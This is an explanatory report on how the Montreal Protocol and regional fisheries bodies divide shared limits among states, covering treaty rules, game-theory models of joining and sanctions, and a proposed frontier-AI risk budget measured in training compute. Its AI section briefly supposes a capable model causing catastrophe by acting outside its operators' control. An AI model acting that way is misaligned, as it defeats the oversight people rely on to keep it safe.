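# Dividing shared limits among sovereign states: the Montreal Protocol, regional fisheries bodies and frontier AI

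## The problem of dividing a limit among sovereign states

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Regional fisheries bodies are organisations of states that manage fish stocks that cross borders or live on the high seas, the waters beyond any state's jurisdiction. In both cases, governments have limited something that many countries use, and have had to divide the limit among themselves with no higher authority to assign shares. People who study limits on the most capable AI systems are interested in how they did so, because rival states would have to divide such a limit too.

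The members of any arrangement of this kind must decide three things. The first is how large the total is, such as how many tonnes of a chemical their factories may make or how many tonnes of tuna their fleets may land in a year. The second is who gets what share. The third is what to do about a state that stays outside, or that joins and then exceeds its share.

The answers depend on one another. A generous total makes the shares easier to settle, because nobody has to give up much, but it may leave the resource unprotected. A state that dislikes its share may refuse to join, and then the total covers only the states that do. Members also have less reason to stay if outsiders lose nothing. Governments can agree on the total but not on the shares. In the dispute over north-east Atlantic mackerel, they accepted a total and then claimed shares that added up to well over 100 percent of it.

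All three decisions appear in the UN Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995), a treaty that sets common rules for fisheries organisations. It obliges states to agree on conservation measures, on "participatory rights such as allocations of allowable catch", and on how to accommodate new members. It also reserves access to a managed stock for states that join the relevant organisation or agree to apply its measures. The treaty has no formula for the shares, so each organisation has to negotiate them.

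### Why nobody can impose the shares

Inside one country, a legislature or regulator can make all three decisions and enforce them. When the US Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, it listed the allowances of the dirtiest plants in the statute. A plant's owner could lobby for a larger allowance beforehand or go to court afterwards, but the cap applied without the owner's consent.

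States can decline to join a treaty, and those that do have no duties under it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work, sets out the rules. Under Article 26, which Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969) reproduces, a treaty in force binds its parties, the states that have accepted it, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, in the United Nations (1980) Treaty Series, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, or non-party, without its consent.

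The legal commentary *Article 34* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not absolute. Some treaty rules become so general that they turn into customary law, which can bind a state that never signed the treaty. This exception matters little for dividing a limit. A broad duty to cooperate over shared fish might become custom, but it is hard to see how a figure such as 4,000 tonnes a year for one named country could.

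Consent also matters after a state has joined. IISD's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) describes two ways that parties can change the Montreal Protocol. An adjustment tightens the schedule for a chemical that the Protocol already controls, and it takes effect automatically. An amendment, which can add new chemicals, needs fresh ratifications, so a state may be a party to the Protocol but not be bound by its newest part. Many fisheries organisations go further and let a member exempt itself from an individual measure by objecting to it. A review by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, found such a procedure in most of the organisations it covered.

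Parties have some power over outsiders. They can refuse to buy an outsider's goods or close their ports to its ships without its consent. A national regulator has far more power than this. Barrett (1990), in *The Problem of Global Environmental Protection*, took the defining feature of global commons problems to be that no global authority has the power to regulate use, so states have to cooperate instead.

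### Free-riding, and two kinds of shared resource

Cooperation is hard to rely on because states can free-ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining themselves. In an invented example, ten states emit the same pollutant. A state that cuts its emissions loses 3 units of benefit, but its cut gives each of the ten states, itself included, 1 unit. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. If one state doesn't cut while the other nine do, it gains 9 and loses nothing. Each state does better by not cutting, whatever the others do, but if they all reason this way, nobody cuts and every state ends up with zero.

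Free-riding differs from cheating, which means breaking a limit one has accepted. A free-rider may never have accepted the limit and so breaks no rule. Barrett (1998) argued that the main constraint on international cooperation is "free-rider deterrence, not compliance enforcement". On this view, getting states to make costly promises is harder than getting them to keep those promises. This is a theoretical claim, and fisheries organisations have had plenty of trouble with members as well as outsiders.

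The severity of free-riding depends partly on what the states share. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, attributed a treaty's success to the skill of its negotiators and the nature of the problem, and doubted that even the most skilled diplomats could always reach the best outcome. The ozone layer and a fish stock pose different kinds of problem.

It is hard to exclude users from either the ozone layer or high-seas fisheries. Stavins (2011) counts stratospheric ozone among open-access resources, those from which nobody can exclude a user. No state can reserve part of the ozone layer for itself, and any state's vessels may in principle fish on the high seas.

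What sets them apart is whether one user's gain comes out of another's. Economists call this subtractability. Protection from ultraviolet light has almost none of it. If the ozone layer recovers, people in a country that did nothing get the same protection as people in a country that closed its factories, and they leave no less for anyone else. Economists call a good like this a public good. A free-rider that goes on making the chemicals does harm of its own, but it cannot take back the good that the others have done. (The exception is when production simply moves from states that cut to states that don't, and then some of the restraint does leak away.)

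Fish are highly subtractable, meaning that what one fleet catches is no longer available to others. If one fleet leaves 1,000 tonnes in the water so that the stock can breed, and a rival fleet catches them the next week, the first fleet has lost the catch and the stock has gained nothing. Restraint by some can therefore be worth very little unless nearly everyone with access to the stock joins in. Economists call such a stock a common-pool resource. Whether a resource is a common-pool resource or a public good can depend on how heavily it is used. *Sustainability and Common-Pool Resources* gives the example of a very large field with very few herders, where one herd's grazing makes almost no difference to the others until more animals arrive. A high-seas stock that only a few boats fish is in much the same position.

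Once there is a ceiling, part of the ozone problem becomes subtractable too. Protection of the ozone layer remains a public good, but permission to produce the controlled chemicals becomes scarce, because an extra tonne for one country means a tonne less for another. The dispute over shares need not be permanent, since the Protocol reduces most of these chemicals to zero or close to it, leaving little or nothing to divide. A healthy fish stock, by contrast, yields a catch every year with no end date, so even a percentage point is worth enough for states to bargain hard over it.

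### The two regimes

The Montreal Protocol grew out of the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework treaty of March 1985 that committed states to research and cooperation but set no limits on any chemical. Governments adopted the Protocol on 16 September 1987 and it entered into force on 1 January 1989, according to WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. It limits both the production and the consumption of the chemicals it covers. These were at first chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, which are used to fight fires. Later amendments added others, including carbon tetrachloride in 1990 and, in 1992, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) that had served as substitutes for CFCs. Developing countries below a set level of consumption per head, known as Article 5 parties,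 have later deadlines, and since 1990 a Multilateral Fund has helped to pay their costs. All states had ratified the Protocol by 2009, and it now has 198 parties. Fewer have ratified the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extends the system to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. IISD counted 173 ratifications in July 2026, and allAfrica's news report *Rwanda* put the number at 176 later in the year.

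Fisheries have no equivalent treaty with a single list of parties. There are some 50 regional fisheries bodies, and most of them can only give advice, according to *Regional fisheries management organizations and advisory bodies* (Løbach, Petersson and colleagues, 2020). Those that can adopt binding measures are called regional fisheries management organisations, or RFMOs. In 2017, 152 states and regional blocs belonged to at least one of the 22 RFMOs that Løbach and colleagues reviewed. The International Pacific Halibut Commission had two members, the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission had five, and the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) had 52. Some RFMOs manage nearly all the fish in a stretch of ocean, and others manage a single group of species. ICCAT manages about 30 species of tuna and similar fish across the Atlantic, under a convention that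 governments signed in 1966 and that took effect in 1969, according to GRID-Arendal's *List of RFMOs*. The usual limit is a total allowable catch, the tonnage that all fleets together may take from a stock in a year, which members then split into national quotas. But FAO found that the tuna commission for the eastern Pacific restricted fishing to vessels on a register and allocated no catch.

In both regimes the limit applies to the state. The treaty does not directly bind a CFC factory or a trawler, so the government has to license the factory, flag the vessel and keep each industry within the national share. Each regime therefore works only if governments agree and then control their own industries.

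### Why the question arises for frontier AI

A frontier AI developer is a company or state laboratory that trains the most capable AI models. There are only a few, mostly in the United States (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and China (such as DeepSeek and Alibaba). Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable model could help someone cause a catastrophe, or cause one itself by acting outside its operators' control. If governments set a ceiling on the total probability of such a catastrophe, that ceiling would be a risk budget for them to divide among those who create the risk.

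If the ceiling is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per year and there are five developers, equal shares allow each to create a risk of 0.2 percent. As long as the risks are small and independent, they add up to very nearly 1 percent. If one developer creates a risk of 0.6 percent, the other four have only 0.4 percent left between them. A sixth developer either gets a share at the expense of the first five or pushes the total over the ceiling. The permitted risk is therefore subtractable, like a catch quota, but the safety that comes from staying under the ceiling is a public good, which also benefits a developer that ignores the ceiling.

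A single government could impose such shares on the companies under its jurisdiction. The United States can regulate American developers and China can regulate Chinese ones, but no regulator has authority over both. Draft treaties on AI exist and the two governments have held talks, but neither has accepted a binding share of any common limit. A risk budget would therefore require the consent of the states involved, as a catch quota does.

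A shared limit on frontier AI would also need a unit. Inspectors can weigh a catch or count drums of refrigerant, but they can't measure the probability of a catastrophe, and expert estimates of it differ widely. Most proposals that need a number therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, this is six times the number of the model's parameters (the adjustable values inside it) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would therefore need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform close to 10^15 operations a second at best. If 10,000 of them ran at 40 percent of that speed, training would take about 17 days.

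Like tonnes, FLOP can be added up and shared out. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, and an outsider can check the figure roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran. Chips in such numbers are expensive, draw a lot of power and are hard to hide. Compute also tracks capability to some degree, since models trained in the same way generally improve with more compute, and the danger is supposed to come from capability.

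Training compute is still a rough measure of risk. Better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed compute limit permits more capable models over time. Two models with equal training compute may also differ greatly in how well their developers have tested and guarded them. Legislators have used the measure anyway. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies to models above 10^26. Both thresholds trigger extra duties for the developer, but neither law caps the compute a developer may use or divides a total among several developers.

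## What game theory predicts about joining, shares and penalties

If no authority can hold states to a treaty, its members must want to stay in it. Economists call a treaty self-enforcing when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out what such treaties could achieve. He concluded that they can do little when many countries share the resource.

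### A treaty among ten states

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, uses the ten identical states from the earlier example of free-riding but raises the cost of a cut from 3 to 3.5. Each cut still gives every state a benefit of 1, so a state would lose 2.5 by cutting alone, and no state cuts alone.

Now suppose some of the states sign a treaty and do whatever is best for them as a group. If three sign, each would gain 3 and lose 3.5 by cutting, so they are better off not cutting. If four sign, each would gain 4 and lose 3.5, a net gain of 0.5, so the treaty is worth carrying out.

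Membership also stops at four. If one of the four leaves, the other three no longer gain from cutting, so they stop, and the leaver's gain falls from 0.5 to zero. Each member therefore does better to stay. An outsider gets a benefit of 4 without cutting. If it joined as a fifth member, its benefit would rise to 5, but cutting would cost it 3.5 and leave it with 1.5, so it stays out. A larger treaty would lose members until four were left, because each leaver saves 3.5 and gives up a benefit of only 1.

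With four members, the ten states gain 26 in total. The four members get 2 of this between them, and the six outsiders get 4 each. If all ten states cut, each would gain 6.5, for a total of 65. The treaty achieves 40 percent of the possible gain, and nearly all of that goes to states that haven't joined.

The treaty secures the smallest share of the possible gain when that gain is largest, a pattern Barrett called "important yet depressing". If a cut cost only 1.5, the treaty would be worthwhile with two members and would stop there, with a total gain of 17 out of a possible 85. If a cut cost 8.5, nine states would join and secure 13.5 out of a possible 15.

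The size of the coalition depends on the model's assumptions. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models countries that choose how much to cut emissions, where each further cut costs more than the last. A country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions multiplied by its own share of world output. With ten equal countries, each would set a tenth of the efficient price. Countries in a coalition set a higher price, but each new member raises it further and gives the others a stronger reason to leave. Only coalitions of two or three are stable, however many countries there are. Ten equal countries would form five pairs, and the average price would be a fifth of the efficient one.

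Negotiators can get every state to sign a treaty by requiring very little of each. Barrett pointed out that states then free-ride by agreeing to weak terms instead of by staying out. Full membership alone is therefore poor evidence that a treaty has solved the problem.

### Adding a trade penalty

Barrett's 1997 paper *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* considered what happens if members restrict trade with outsiders. In the ten-state example, if each member's restrictions cost each outsider 0.5 and there are six members, an outsider still gets a benefit of 6 from their cuts but loses 3 in trade.

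| Members | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider, no penalty | Gain of each outsider, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | – |

An outsider considering joining compares its own gain with a member's gain in the next row down. With four members, it gets 2 outside and would get 1.5 as a member, so it stays out and the treaty of four remains stable. With five members, it gets 2.5 either way. With more than five, an outsider gains more by joining. The seventh state to join raises its gain from 3 to 3.5. Each new member adds to the penalty on those still outside, and states keep joining until all ten are members. Full membership is also stable, because a state that left would see its gain fall from 6.5 to 4.5.

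The penalty changes the kind of decision that states face. Barrett compared joining such a treaty to a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what most of the others are doing. This means that a penalty can also reduce the total gain. If it attracts no new members and the four existing members impose it anyway, the total falls from 26 to 14.

The difficulty is getting past five members. A minimum participation clause, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, can help. Suppose the ten-state treaty binds nobody until seven states have ratified it. A state that ratifies early loses nothing while it waits, because it doesn't have to cut yet. If it is the seventh to ratify, its gain rises from zero to 3.5. If seven others have already ratified, the penalty makes joining worthwhile. Ratifying therefore never leaves a state worse off, whatever the others do.

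Without the penalty, a clause like this would be much weaker. If a treaty required all ten states to ratify and one refused, the other nine could gain 5.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead, or gain nothing by sticking to it. The state that refused can expect them to go ahead, so the clause would not make its ratification indispensable in practice.

### When a penalty is credible

In practice, a state that restricts trade to penalize a non-member loses suppliers or customers of its own, a loss not counted so far. The threat is credible only if, once a state has refused to join, members would rather restrict trade with it than go on trading as usual.

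If the only effect of banning trade with one outsider is that a member loses 0.2 in business, the member would rather keep trading, and an outsider that knows this can ignore the threat. But open trade may also let polluting factories move to the outsider's territory. If the extra pollution would do the member 0.3 in harm, the member is better off with the ban. Economists call this movement of production "leakage", and Barrett thought it was the main reason the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were credible. Leakage makes it harder for a few states to protect the ozone layer on their own, but it also gives them a reason to cut off trade with the rest.

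Large penalties are less credible than small ones because they usually do more harm to the states imposing them. This is a problem when states would save a lot by staying out, since only a large penalty will bring them in. However, a penalty that keeps states from leaving should also keep members from cheating, because a member can gain no more by cheating than by acting as if it had never joined. Barrett argued that if the penalty deters a member from doing that, smaller breaches are easy to deter.

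If a threat works, nobody has to carry it out. *Trade sanctions and green trade liberalization* (2010) shows this for tariffs on countries that fall short of environmental standards, provided the standards are not too strict relative to the damage from pollution. This result makes penalties hard to study. When a treaty has full membership and has never used its sanctions, the threat may have worked, or the states may have wanted to join anyway.

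Nordhaus's proposed climate club would use a broader penalty than a ban on trade in the polluting goods. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Barrett had objected to climate sanctions tailored to each product because it is virtually impossible to calculate the emissions behind every traded good. A uniform tariff avoids this calculation. Nordhaus estimated that a fairly low tariff would produce high participation for target carbon prices up to $50 a ton.

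He presented the club as an idealised blueprint, which depends on members' ability to penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubted that trade restrictions strong enough to matter would be credible or legitimate. He preferred to split the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

### Why fishing states find it harder

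A fish caught by one state is no longer available to others, so outsiders can undo the members' restraint as well as benefit from it. *Stability and Success of Regional Fisheries Management Organizations* (Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues, 2008) models this among states that share a stock.

In their model, a fleet's catch depends on its fishing effort (days at sea, for example) and on how many fish there are. States first decide whether to join an organisation. Its members then choose the effort that maximises their joint profit, while each outsider maximises its own. If the other fleets together cut their effort by 10 units, an outsider's best response is to increase its effort by 5.

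When all fleets have the same costs, round numbers can illustrate the profits. A single manager of the whole stock earns 36, two rivals earn 16 each, and three earn 9 each. An organisation counts as one rival, however many members it has.

Two states that cooperate split the 36 and get 18 each. Either would get 16 by leaving, so both stay. Three states that cooperate get 12 each, but a state that leaves gets 16, so one leaves. The remaining two then share 16, or 8 each. Either could get 9 by fishing alone, so their organisation breaks up as well. In this model, no cooperation survives among three or more identical states.

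Pintassilgo and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations with randomly drawn fishing costs, since real fleets have different costs. An organisation that included every fishing state was likely only when there were two or three such states. With seven, the estimated chance that none would want to leave was zero. But larger differences in cost made cooperation more successful, because an organisation can let its lowest-cost fleet do all the fishing and share out the higher profit. This requires some governments to keep their fleets in port in return for money, which may be harder to agree on than the model assumes.

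New members are a further problem. According to Pintassilgo and colleagues, a 1997 paper by Kaitala and Munro, *The Management of High Seas Fisheries*, studied this problem by comparing what an organisation's founders earn by cooperating with what they earn if everyone competes. Hypothetically, two founders might earn 30 each while they compete, and 50 each once they agree to fish less and the stock recovers. The recovery then attracts two more states, which had no reason to come when fish were scarce. If all four share the total of 100 equally, the founders get 25 each, less than they earned while competing. Founders who expect this may decide not to rebuild the stock.

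Keeping the newcomers out of the organisation doesn't solve this, because they can still fish. In Pintassilgo and colleagues' model, a newcomer that fishes as an outsider reduces the stock and everyone else's profits. If it joins instead, and its fleet is less efficient than the best existing fleet, the members' total profit stays the same but has to be divided among more states.

### Why a state with a small share can bargain hard

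In the fisheries model, a state will accept a share only if it is worth at least what the state could get by leaving, which may have little to do with its past catch. In the three-state example, each state could get 16 by leaving while the other two stayed together. The three states would therefore need at least 48 in total, but cooperation yields only 36, so no division of the catch can satisfy all of them.

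Small states can have a strong bargaining position. Suppose a fish stock yields a profit of 100 when all states cooperate, and a small state receives 5. If it leaves and fishes as it likes, its profit rises to 15 and the others' profit falls from 95 to 70. The small state keeps everything it earns from the extra fishing, while the others bear most of the damage because most of the fish would have been theirs. It will therefore refuse any share below 15, and the others are better off giving it any share below 30 than letting it leave.

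Hannesson (2013), in *Implicit Cooperation?*, found something similar in a model of north-east Atlantic mackerel. The fish appeared in large numbers in Icelandic waters in 2007, and Iceland began catching them outside the existing agreement. Hannesson modelled the EU, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and the high-seas fishery as five players, using catch data from 1977 to 2011. In the model, with the fish distributed as they were in 2011, Iceland more than doubled its long-run profit by leaving a cooperative arrangement, while the remaining players lost about half of theirs.

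The strength of Iceland's position depended on why the mackerel had moved. If they spread into Icelandic waters only when the stock was large, which Hannesson put at above 3.5 million tonnes, Iceland would still gain if it alone left the agreement. But if everyone then competed, the other fleets would keep the stock below that level and Iceland would have almost nothing to catch. If the distribution instead varied at random, Iceland and the Faroe Islands would make slightly more with no cooperation than with full cooperation, so they could threaten to let the agreement collapse and lose nothing if it did.

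The model predicted far larger catches than the fleets took. It implied that Iceland and the Faroe Islands would each catch about a million tonnes in their first year outside an agreement. By 2011 Iceland had gradually reached 160,000 tonnes and the Faroe Islands 120,000, and the stock was still above 4 million tonnes. Hannesson thought a lack of fleet capacity was an unlikely explanation, because the governments had set their own quotas. He suggested that they held back because they knew unrestrained competition would ruin everyone. This is a conjecture, and the data cover only the first few years of the dispute.

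### What side payments change

States can also offer money to those that would otherwise stay out, but this achieves little when the states are identical. In the ten-state pollution example without a trade penalty, the four members could pay a fifth state to join. Joining would leave that state 2.5 worse off, but its pollution cut would be worth 4 in total to the other four, so they could afford to compensate it. However, any of the five could then leave and gain 4 as an outsider. Keeping them all in would therefore take 4 for each member, or 20 in total, but the five together gain only 7.5 from the treaty.

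Barrett concluded that payments by themselves have virtually no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain. He thought that payments under the Montreal Protocol had mainly replaced the problem of getting poor countries to cut their emissions with the problem of getting rich countries to keep paying for those cuts, in addition to making their own.

Payments matter more when states differ. Suppose one of the ten states cares little about the pollution and gets a benefit of only 0.2 from each cut. If it joins the other nine, its own cut costs it 3.5 and the ten cuts bring it 2, a loss of 1.5. If it stays out, it gets 1.8 but loses 4.5 in trade, a loss of 2.7. It therefore joins, but it would have preferred no treaty. Its cut is worth 9 to the other members, so they can easily compensate it. Barrett considered sanctions acceptable against free-riders but not against states with no interest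 in what the treaty protects. In his view, the payments to developing countries helped make the Montreal Protocol's threat of sanctions fair.

### Testing the assumptions

The ten-state model treats all states as identical. Large countries have more reason than small ones to cut emissions without an agreement, because they keep more of the benefit of their own cuts. Using the actual sizes of economies, Nordhaus estimated that countries acting separately would set an average carbon price of about 12 percent of the efficient level. That is roughly what one would expect from eight equal countries, although the world has nearly 200.

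Differences between states can also undermine a trade penalty. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and the damage they suffer from pollution. Depending partly on how far the groups differ, the threat of an embargo can secure a global agreement that would otherwise fall apart, or it can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

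Another assumption is that everyone knows the payoffs, and small errors in them can change the result. If each member's restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.5, a state gains by joining only when the other nine are already in. At 0.25 no state ever gains by joining, and even a treaty with all ten members would start to lose them. Negotiators are unlikely to know these values so precisely. States also have an incentive to exaggerate how well they would do outside an agreement, and in the mackerel case even the biologists didn't know why the fish had moved.

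The example also has states choose only once, whereas real governments meet repeatedly and can punish free-riding later. In theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome this way, including full cooperation. Barrett objected that this result assumes states never renegotiate. Suppose all ten states have agreed to stop cutting if anyone leaves. When one does, the other nine can still gain 5.5 each by continuing to cut, so they have good reason to forgive the leaver and keep the treaty going. A state that foresees this has little to fear from leaving. One of Barrett's two 1994 models allowed for repeated play and renegotiation, and it too implied that agreements achieve little.

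The objection applies to three or more players. Two states can sustain cooperation by responding to each other's behaviour, even if they are free to renegotiate. Small groups of neighbours may also do better than the ten-state example suggests because they deal with one another more often, which could help explain the restraint in the mackerel fishery. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so a limit on AI might be close to a two-player problem, though a race for the lead could make leaving an agreement much more tempting.

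## How the Montreal Protocol's text divides the reductions

The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol agreed on a percentage cut for each party rather than a world total for CFCs to be shared out. Under Article 2 of the original treaty, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), each party cuts its production and consumption from their 1986 levels by the same percentage as every other party.

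Suppose three states consumed 300, 100 and 10 tonnes in 1986. A 50 percent cut limits them to 150, 50 and 5 tonnes. These limits add up to 205 tonnes, but nobody had to negotiate that total. If the second state stays out of the treaty, the other two keep the same limits, which add up to 155 tonnes.

Economists call this grandfathering, which means each participant's share is proportional to its past use. It reduced the bargaining over shares to a single number, but it favoured heavy users. In the example, the largest consumer keeps 30 times as much as the smallest, whatever their populations. An industrial country with no CFC factory in 1986 had a production baseline of zero, so it could not start making CFCs later.

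Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, after the 1986 baseline year had ended, so none of them could raise its baseline by telling its factories to produce more. A government could still report a false figure. Article 7 gave each new party three months to submit its 1986 data and allowed "the best possible estimates" where the party had no data. Industrial countries that joined late got no easier terms, because Article 17 required them to meet at once whatever limits then applied to the first parties.

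### How a party counts its consumption

A tonne of one chemical can destroy more ozone than a tonne of another, so the treaty gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, which is its effect relative to CFC-11. Multiplying tonnes by this number gives ODP-tonnes. In the 1987 list, CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 have a potential of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8 and CFC-115 has 0.6. Each party then applies one formula:

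consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose a party makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in a year. Its production is 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 ODP-tonnes. It also imports 20 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports 30 tonnes of CFC-11, so its consumption is 140 + 20 − 30 = 130 ODP-tonnes.

If the 30 tonnes go to a non-party instead, the exporting party may not subtract them, and its consumption is 160 tonnes. This rule has applied since 1 January 1993, according to both the original treaty and *Article 3*, a page from the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Protocol. Under the 1987 text, an industrial country could still sell CFCs to non-parties after that date, but every tonne it sold counted against its own limit. The parties later agreed to ban such exports from the same date, so the counting rule had little effect.

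A party can offset the three CFC-11 figures in its accounts against one another, and it can offset one CFC against another. A party that makes 80 tonnes less CFC-11 may make 100 tonnes more CFC-113. It cannot use the saving to make halons, which have ozone-depleting potentials of 3 to 10, because they have a separate limit.

The Protocol's definition of "consumption" excludes any chemical inside a manufactured product, so a country that imports a refrigerator does not count the CFC-12 in its pipes. It also excludes whatever a party destroys by an approved method and, under later amendments, whatever it recycles or uses up as an ingredient of other chemicals. The formula therefore measures new chemical entering the market rather than emissions, and CFCs that leak in 1995 from a refrigerator built in 1985 are not counted in 1995. This means a government only has to monitor a few factories and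 its customs posts, not the refrigerators in millions of homes.

The Protocol limits production and consumption separately. If the figures in the example are for 1986, a 50 percent cut leaves the party with limits of 70 ODP-tonnes for production and 65 for consumption. If the treaty had limited production alone, countries without factories would have had no limit and would have had to compete for a shrinking supply. According to the WTO, the double control protects both producers and importers, who might otherwise have faced steep price rises or had to overproduce.

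### The schedule and how it tightened

The 1987 treaty required industrial countries to freeze their CFC consumption from July 1989, cut it by a fifth from July 1993 and halve it from July 1998. It required only a freeze for halons, from 1992.

The parties soon went much further. In June 1990, representatives of 60 countries met in London to renegotiate the treaty, which had so far failed to halt the loss of ozone (Gallagher 1992, *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*). Common CFCs and halons stay in the atmosphere for 75 to 110 years. Only about 1 percent of what is already there breaks down each year, so the chemicals can go on accumulating even if factories halve their output.

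The parties brought the dates forward again at later meetings. The table compares the treaty's original limits with those in its current text, as given in *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which includes all changes up to 2018. The figures are percentages of each industrial country's 1986 CFC consumption.

| From | 1987 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
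| July 1989 | 100 | 100 |
| July 1993 | 80 | 100 |
| January 1994 | 80 | 25 |
| January 1996 | 80 | 0 |
| July 1998 | 50 | 0 |

(The current text also has a limit of 150 percent for July 1991 to December 1992. This looks like a relaxation, but the period lasts 18 months, so the yearly rate is unchanged.)

Halon consumption had to reach zero sooner, in 1994. For six and a half years, each industrial country's CFC limit was a share of its own 1986 use, and after that the limit was zero for all of them.

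Chemicals that came under control later have later baselines. The baseline year is 1989 for carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two industrial solvents, and 1991 for methyl bromide, a pesticide.

HCFCs needed a different approach because companies were adopting them as substitutes for CFCs. A limit based only on past HCFC use would have left little room for a country that still relied on CFCs, so the parties added an allowance for the switch. An industrial country's baseline is its HCFC consumption in 1989 plus 2.8 percent of its CFC consumption in that year, both in ODP-tonnes. Because HCFCs do far less damage per tonne than CFCs, the 2.8 percent allows a much larger share by weight. HCFC-22, the most common one, has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055, so a country could use about 51 extra tonnes of it for every 100 tonnes of CFC-12 it consumed in 1989.

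### Exceptions for industrial countries

The negotiators wrote in exceptions for some governments that a uniform percentage cut suited badly. The Soviet Union's five-year plan for 1986 to 1990, for example, already provided for new CFC plants. Article 2(6) let an industrial country add the output of such plants to its 1986 baseline. The country had to have begun or contracted for the plants before 16 September 1987, the day the Protocol was signed, provided for them in national legislation before 1987, and finished them by the end of 1990. If a country made 50,000 tonnes in 1986 and had a 10,000-tonne plant under construction, its baseline became 60,000 tonnes, and a 50 percent cut left it with 30,000 tonnes instead of 25,000. The extra output could not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person. Because plants had to be begun or contracted for before the signing, nobody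 could then order a new one to claim the exception.

The European Community wanted its members to count as one consumer. Article 2(8) lets the members of such a bloc meet their consumption limits jointly. One member may exceed its own limit by 10 tonnes if another stays 10 tonnes below. The arrangement applies only if every member state and the bloc itself have joined the Protocol, so a single member could block it for the others by not joining. In 1987 it covered only consumption, and each member kept a separate production limit. The Kigali Amendment also allows joint limits on HFC production.

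Cutting production in every country could leave producers with half-empty factories, and two half-empty factories cost more to run than one full one. The protocol therefore lets countries transfer production limits. If two countries made 10,000 and 20,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, a 50 percent cut gives them limits of 5,000 and 10,000 tonnes. The first can close its factory and transfer its 5,000 tonnes to the second, which then makes 15,000. Total production stays the same. The 1987 text allowed such transfers only if they involved a country that had made less than 25,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, but any party may now transfer any part of its production limit. Consumption limits are much less flexible. Outside a bloc like the European Community, an industrial country may transfer only HCFC consumption, only to another industrial country, and only if its own CFC consumption in 1989 was no more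 than 0.25 kilograms per person.

Industrial countries could also exceed their production limits to supply developing countries. At the 50 percent stage of the 1987 schedule, the margin was 15 percent of the baseline, so a country with a baseline of 100 could make up to 65. After industrial countries stopped using CFCs, their factories could still make shrinking amounts for developing countries until the end of 2009.

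Even a limit of zero has exceptions. The parties may together permit the amount of a chemical needed for uses they agree are essential. A country that wants the chemical must apply, and the other parties decide whether the use has no workable alternative and is either necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society. The best-known case was CFCs in asthma inhalers. For methyl bromide, the use must be "critical" rather than essential. This test is easier to pass because a country can argue that losing the chemical would seriously disrupt a market. Methyl bromide that exporters use to fumigate goods for quarantine or before shipment does not count towards the limit.

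The treaty sets out in advance a narrower exception for HCFCs. Until 2030, industrial countries may consume up to 0.5 percent of their baseline each year to service old cooling and fire-fighting equipment, make rocket engines and treat burns.

Exceptions like these can leave a limit with no practical effect. Most of the Montreal Protocol's exceptions have an end date or a ceiling, or need the other parties' approval. The quarantine exception has none of these and is the most obvious gap.

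### A separate baseline for developing countries

A share based on 1986 consumption would have been very small for a poor country. Article 5 therefore gives special terms to any developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person when it joined, or at any time up to the start of 1999.

These Article 5 parties could delay the cuts by ten years. Their baseline was their average consumption from 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. For example, a country of 100 million people that consumed 5,000 tonnes in 1986 could increase this to as much as 30,000 tonnes by the mid-1990s. If it averaged 20,000 tonnes from 1995 to 1997, that would be its baseline, four times what it would have been under the rule for industrial countries.

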